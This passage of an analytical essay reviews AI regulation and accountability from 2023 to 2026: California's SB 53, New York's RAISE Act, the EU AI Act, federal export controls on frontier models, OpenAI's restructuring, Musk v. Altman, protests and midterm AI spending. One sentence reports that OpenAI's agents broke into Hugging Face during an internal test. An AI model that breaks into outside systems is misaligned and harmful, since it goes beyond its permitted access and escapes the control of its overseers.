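SB 53, which he signed a year later, is mostly about disclosure. Besides their safety frameworks, large developers must publish a report on each major new model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't ban releasing a dangerous model or require an outside audit. Its penalties are also smaller, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a company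 10 percent of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or $100 million for a $1 billion training run.

New York made a similar change within a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties modelled on California's. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

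So both states adopted much of the disclosure and incident reporting that Toner wanted, but neither adopted her proposal for auditors. States may be starting to require audits, however. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes mandatory third-party audits as fast becoming the standard for states, and gives Illinois as an example.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these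 rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the administration urged Congress to set a uniform national standard, according to Koonin. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court. The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt to pre-empt (override) state law since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

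The most serious offer to supporters of state AI laws came in June 2026, in the draft Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the bill would freeze those laws for three years and, in return, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

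People disagree about how much the states would lose. Tech Times presented the draft as a freeze on consumer protections, but Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* reported that it would displace state law only on frontier safety and catastrophic risk. The narrower reading is hardly more comforting for the AI safety community, because those are the state laws it cares about most. Still, someone who values audits more than published frameworks could reasonably accept the exchange. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

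### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting requirement, on his first day back in office in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, he signed a new order. It told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government would get up to 30 days with a model before its release. A reaction posted on LessWrong in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order stated that nothing in it authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

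Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress).

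The think tank argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare reached the same conclusion, as did critics who wanted less regulation. On the day of OpenAI's limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the release. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

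In the autumn, the White House also moved back towards self-regulation by publishing a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with leading AI companies, one of which it had forced to withdraw its products a few months earlier. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path to an industry standard but warned that it left questions unanswered.

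### What the crisis changed

Most of this would probably have happened even if the board had never fired Altman. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a forerunner of SB 1047 in September 2023. Biden signed his order on October 30, and the first international AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park in England two days later. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that 28 countries signed the summit's declaration. The June 2026 order was a response to alarm about Mythos's hacking abilities, not to anything OpenAI's directors had said.

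The best case that the crisis directly affected regulation is in Europe, though the European Parliament had already voted for binding rules on general-purpose models in June. On the weekend of the crisis, news broke that France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of these models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Within days, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said the drama at OpenAI showed that lawmakers could not rely on voluntary agreements. The crisis gave him a good argument for a position he already held. Negotiators agreed on binding rules three weeks after the firing.

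In the United States, the crisis mainly supplied witnesses for the case for regulation. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that Toner appeared with William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, at a Senate hearing subtitled "Insiders' Perspectives". As a former OpenAI board member, Toner had been one of the company's safeguards and could tell senators firsthand that such safeguards were fragile. It is hard to find a law that passed because of this testimony, and California's governor vetoed the state's strongest AI bill less than two weeks after the hearing.

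### Would regulators do any better?

Governments want AI companies to succeed too. According to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, said that the companies need contracts and light regulation while the government needs AI systems, and that managing this mutual dependence might take a new public-private hybrid. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a report that the US government could take a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and other leading companies. A stake that size in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, so a delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion. That loss is small compared with the federal budget, so military demand and fear of falling behind China would probably matter more. AI companies' election spending adds to the pressure.

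Toner thought the fear of China was a weaker argument against regulation than it seemed. She told the Senate in 2024 that China already regulated AI, faced economic difficulties and was far from overtaking the United States. She also said that well-designed rules need not slow American companies. Chinese models have improved a great deal since then. Her point about rules has held up better, since a duty to report accidents takes little time away from research.

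Officials also know less than the companies. Toner said that a typical Senate staffer might cover technology, trade, veterans, agriculture and education. More knowledge would not settle who should set the standard for a safe model or who should decide whether a model meets it, two questions Lorica (2026) raises in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan's most important parts, including audits and tests for severe risks, depended on groundwork the plan did not mention.

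Toner's answer was to build up knowledge before using strong powers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a fuller case for this, arguing that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but become able to regulate competently if it proves necessary. The danger is that the moment when regulation becomes necessary may be hard to recognise, or may pass quickly. But OpenAI's directors also knew less than the executives they oversaw, and unlike a regulator, they could not use the threat of a fine to make anyone answer their questions.

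Some critics also worry that rules protect the biggest companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns for less regulation, argued that alarm about AI can be profitable for dominant firms. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which wants more regulation, said that now that the companies can't oppose every rule, their next best move is to put themselves "in the driver's seat" (AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*).

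How much regulation protects the leading companies depends on the rule. A $5 million audit would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01 percent at one earning $50 billion. SB 53 reduces some of this disadvantage by exempting smaller companies from its heaviest duties. A licence that takes a new company months to get would protect the leaders much more than a duty to publish test results. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if strict rules would simply have helped it.

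Another objection, that officials might misuse their power, became more urgent because of the events of June 2026. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts when it restricted the company's models. The Center for American Progress accepted that the restriction might have been legitimate, but warned that a secret system could let a president favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a new model. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, also found few clear limits on the government's power to punish AI companies.

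### Who can stop a release now?

| Authority | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Restrict a model through export controls, as it did in June 2026 | It has published no standard that a model must meet |
| European Commission | Require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Its power covers only the EU market |
| California and New York | Fine companies that break disclosure and reporting rules | Neither state's AI safety law lets officials block a model for being dangerous |
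| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Enforce OpenAI's promises about safety | The promises bind only OpenAI |

Employees could not get around the first two by changing companies. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could defeat the board by threatening to move to Microsoft and continue their work there. Anthropic's staff, however, could not have put Fable back online by changing employers, and a rule that applies to every developer would still apply at their next company.

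The Commerce Department's power also shares a weakness with the board's, because a few people can make a drastic decision without explaining it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model if the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. It calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at this.

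Even a well-designed power to block releases wouldn't cover models that developers are still testing or using internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was a release for a regulator to block. Lorica thinks one of the more practical proposals, at least in principle, is to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors. SB 53 already requires large developers to tell California about the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but it doesn't let the state order them to stop.

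## What have public pressure and lawsuits achieved?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware won safety promises from OpenAI in 2025, during a public fight over the company's structure, and can hold the company to them. That fight is the clearest success for public pressure so far. Critics have also gone to court, protested and spent heavily on elections, but the results are harder to judge.

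### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run its business. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the corporation and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education, but it would have lost the power that the board used to fire Altman in 2023.

Former employees led much of the opposition. In April 2025, twelve of them asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, which gives the court the views of people outside the case. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about his part in the exit agreements.

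Less than two weeks later, more than 30 people published an open letter to the two attorneys general under the name "Not For Private Gain". The signatories included nine former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They wanted the officials to keep the nonprofit in control and to make OpenAI explain how the plan served its mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) relies heavily on Altman's words. In May 2023 he had told Congress that nonprofit control, capped profits and an independent board kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

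It helped that they wrote to people who could stop the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees charities' assets in the state, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. Goldman reported that OpenAI needed approval from both states and had to complete the plan by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank. Unlike the pending share sale that had helped Altman in November 2023, this investment helped the officials, because OpenAI could lose billions if they took too long.

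On May 5, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that this might be a step in the right direction but that OpenAI had given too few details. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) defended its revised plan in a letter to Bonta. According to a forum summary, *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, OpenAI conceded in the letter that nonprofit oversight had put investors off. By the critics' count, the revised plan would still have removed five of six important safeguards. OpenAI had therefore conceded much less in its announcement than it seemed to, and campaigners still had not won most of their demands.

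That June, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, an online collection of evidence about the company's leadership and governance. One part covers conflicts of interest among Altman and the directors. The Not For Private Gain campaigners later cited it when they questioned whether some of OpenAI's "independent" directors were.

Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the result with the original plan:

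| What campaigners wanted to keep | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | No | Partly, through choosing directors and a veto on safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the 20 concessions |
| Mostly independent board | Not promised | Yes, but the board decides who is independent |
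| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | No | No |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and help, a safer project that is close to AGI | Not promised | Yes, as a principle, but not in the company's legal charter |

The campaigners still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's mission, but called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan. The nonprofit's planned stake also grew. Early in 2025 the press reported that it would get about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. It ended up with 26 percent, worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's higher valuation explains only part of the increase, since 9 to 19 percent would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion at the new valuation. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the cap, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI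 built AGI.

It is hard to say how much of this the campaign caused. Not For Private Gain cited a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was already considering giving the nonprofit special powers over the board, possibly to stop Musk from taking over the company. So Altman and his allies had their own reasons to let a friendly nonprofit choose the directors. Those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would accept a rule that its directors must ignore shareholders' interests in decisions about safety. The attorneys general insisted on that rule, and the campaigners had spent months giving them arguments for it. A lawyer in Jennings's office also called OpenAI's charter, with its promise to help a safer project, one of the key concessions. The April letter had listed that promise among the safeguards at risk.

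The campaigners also named five signs that OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously: a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise, an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, staff for the safety committee, more openness, and directors who kept their two roles apart. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second nonprofit director who was not on the corporation's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, appears to meet that requirement, and few people know more about AI safety. But he can do little if the safety committee has no staff of its own.

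### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, thought the attorneys general had failed to hold OpenAI accountable. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), he said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". Bonta had declined to join Musk's lawsuit that April.

Musk had first sued in February 2024. He had given OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020, and he argued that its leaders had broken their founding agreement with him by putting profit ahead of safety and the public good. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out some of his claims in May 2025 but let others go ahead, including fraud and unjust enrichment (unfairly profiting at someone else's expense). Shortly before the trial, Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and for Altman to lose his seat on the board.

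On May 18, 2026, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, which usually runs from when the person learned of the alleged wrong or should have. OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary was almost five years old when Musk sued. Because the case was decided on timing, the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises, or that it would have lost if Musk had sued in time.

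The trial was more useful as a source of evidence. Lawyers could make Murati and Sutskever answer questions about Altman's firing under oath, which no journalist or forum writer could do. But the answers came two and a half years after the firing, too late to help the directors, and a rival of OpenAI had paid for the case. The questioning also embarrassed Musk, who said that his own company, xAI, had "partly" trained its model on the output of OpenAI's models.

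The trial would have disappointed anyone hoping for a public hearing on the dangers of AI. Musk's side had called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had also signed the Not For Private Gain letter, but Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the trial's scope.

Few people in the AI safety community could bring a case like this, because most never gave OpenAI millions of dollars and have no contract with it. The attorneys general can enforce a charity's duties on the public's behalf, so persuading them was cheaper than suing and achieved more. The verdict leaves the attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI in place.

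### Protest

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree to pause the training of the most powerful models. It keeps its protests legal. Stop AI, formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, wants a ban on AGI. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office handed Altman a subpoena on stage in San Francisco for the trial of some of these protesters.

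A common objection to confrontation is that it drives away the movement's allies inside AI companies, who can sign petitions, report wrongdoing or support a cautious board. The best evidence for this comes from late 2025, when Stop AI expelled one of its founders after another leader accused the founder of punching him in an argument about the group. The founder then disappeared, and Stop AI warned the police and OpenAI that he might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack happened, but a safety researcher who spent that day behind locked doors would have had good reason to avoid anyone who called themselves an AI protester.

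There is also evidence against the objection. By the summer of 2026, activists had been protesting outside AI companies for about three years, yet 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for some of the tools that a pause would need. The protests evidently had not made the idea of a pause unacceptable inside the company. They might even have helped, since a petition can look moderate next to a group that blocks doors. But the petition did not use the word "stop", so the employees who signed it may still reject the ban that Stop AI wants.

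Protesters marched in San Francisco in July 2026, the same month as the petition and the Hugging Face breach. The breach alone could have caused any change in the companies' behaviour that summer, so the march is a poor test of what protest can achieve.

How much the loss of allies matters depends on the strategy. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers ahead. People who want a responsible company to win need allies there, while those who want every company to stop can accept losing some, as long as they gain more support from voters.

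### Leading the Future and the midterms

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that Greg Brockman helped fund, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the network hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat a hostile senator in 2024. Such a group doesn't need to win every race, because spending heavily to defeat one politician can frighten many others.

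The venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million, about a third of what the network had raised when The Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of lying about its role in the group.

A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it go to elections. So a campaign to regulate AI companies from outside depended partly on money from one of them and its chief executive.

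By one count, the safety side spent more than its opponents. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $44.4 million in spending by super PACs that favour stronger rules and $27.9 million by those that favour lighter ones. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million, and the sums for individual races also vary by source.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores by Leading the Future; about $15 million for him by Public First | Bores lost |
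| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) by groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) by Leading the Future; $857,000 for his opponent by Public First | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary by Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later by Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
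| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) by Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) by Public First | Ricketts won |

The figures come from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

Bores was the most important target because he co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future beat him in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8.1 million may have bought very little. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

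After that, the industry became much more cautious. Sledge found that AI super PACs put only 5 percent of their direct spending in the general election into contested races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In South Carolina, Graham's opponent mocked her industry support by calling her "Data Center Darline". Even Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

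By Gage's count, all 11 candidates opposed by two smaller safety groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. (OpenAI employees were among Guardrails Alliance's early donors.) But win rates are easy to misread. Fairshake boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

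The safety groups' record needs the same scrutiny, because many of the candidates they attacked would probably have lost anyway. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The Republicans whom Public First backed in Florida and Alabama also lost to Democrats.

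The elections have made the industry's threat less believable. Members of Congress who support strict AI rules have less reason to fear Leading the Future than they did a year ago, and those who take its money now have to worry about how voters will react. No law has come out of the elections yet, since the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027.

### What voters are worried about

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres, which hardly featured in earlier elections, were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks pointed out that more people said the same about other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and thought it unclear how strongly AI had affected the results. The poll also left out the many adults who skip midterm elections.

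The wording is a bigger problem for the AI safety community. The question combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Someone angry about a noisy building site or a higher electricity bill would give the same answer as someone who fears losing control of AI. Rouhandeh reported that a CNN poll in September found more than 75 percent of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. That figure also combines mild unease with dread.

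Votes on data centres themselves were much clearer. On election day, local voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. Politicians could respond by restricting new data centres while doing nothing about how companies test their models. A shortage of data centres might slow AI development somewhat, but companies could build them in other states or abroad.
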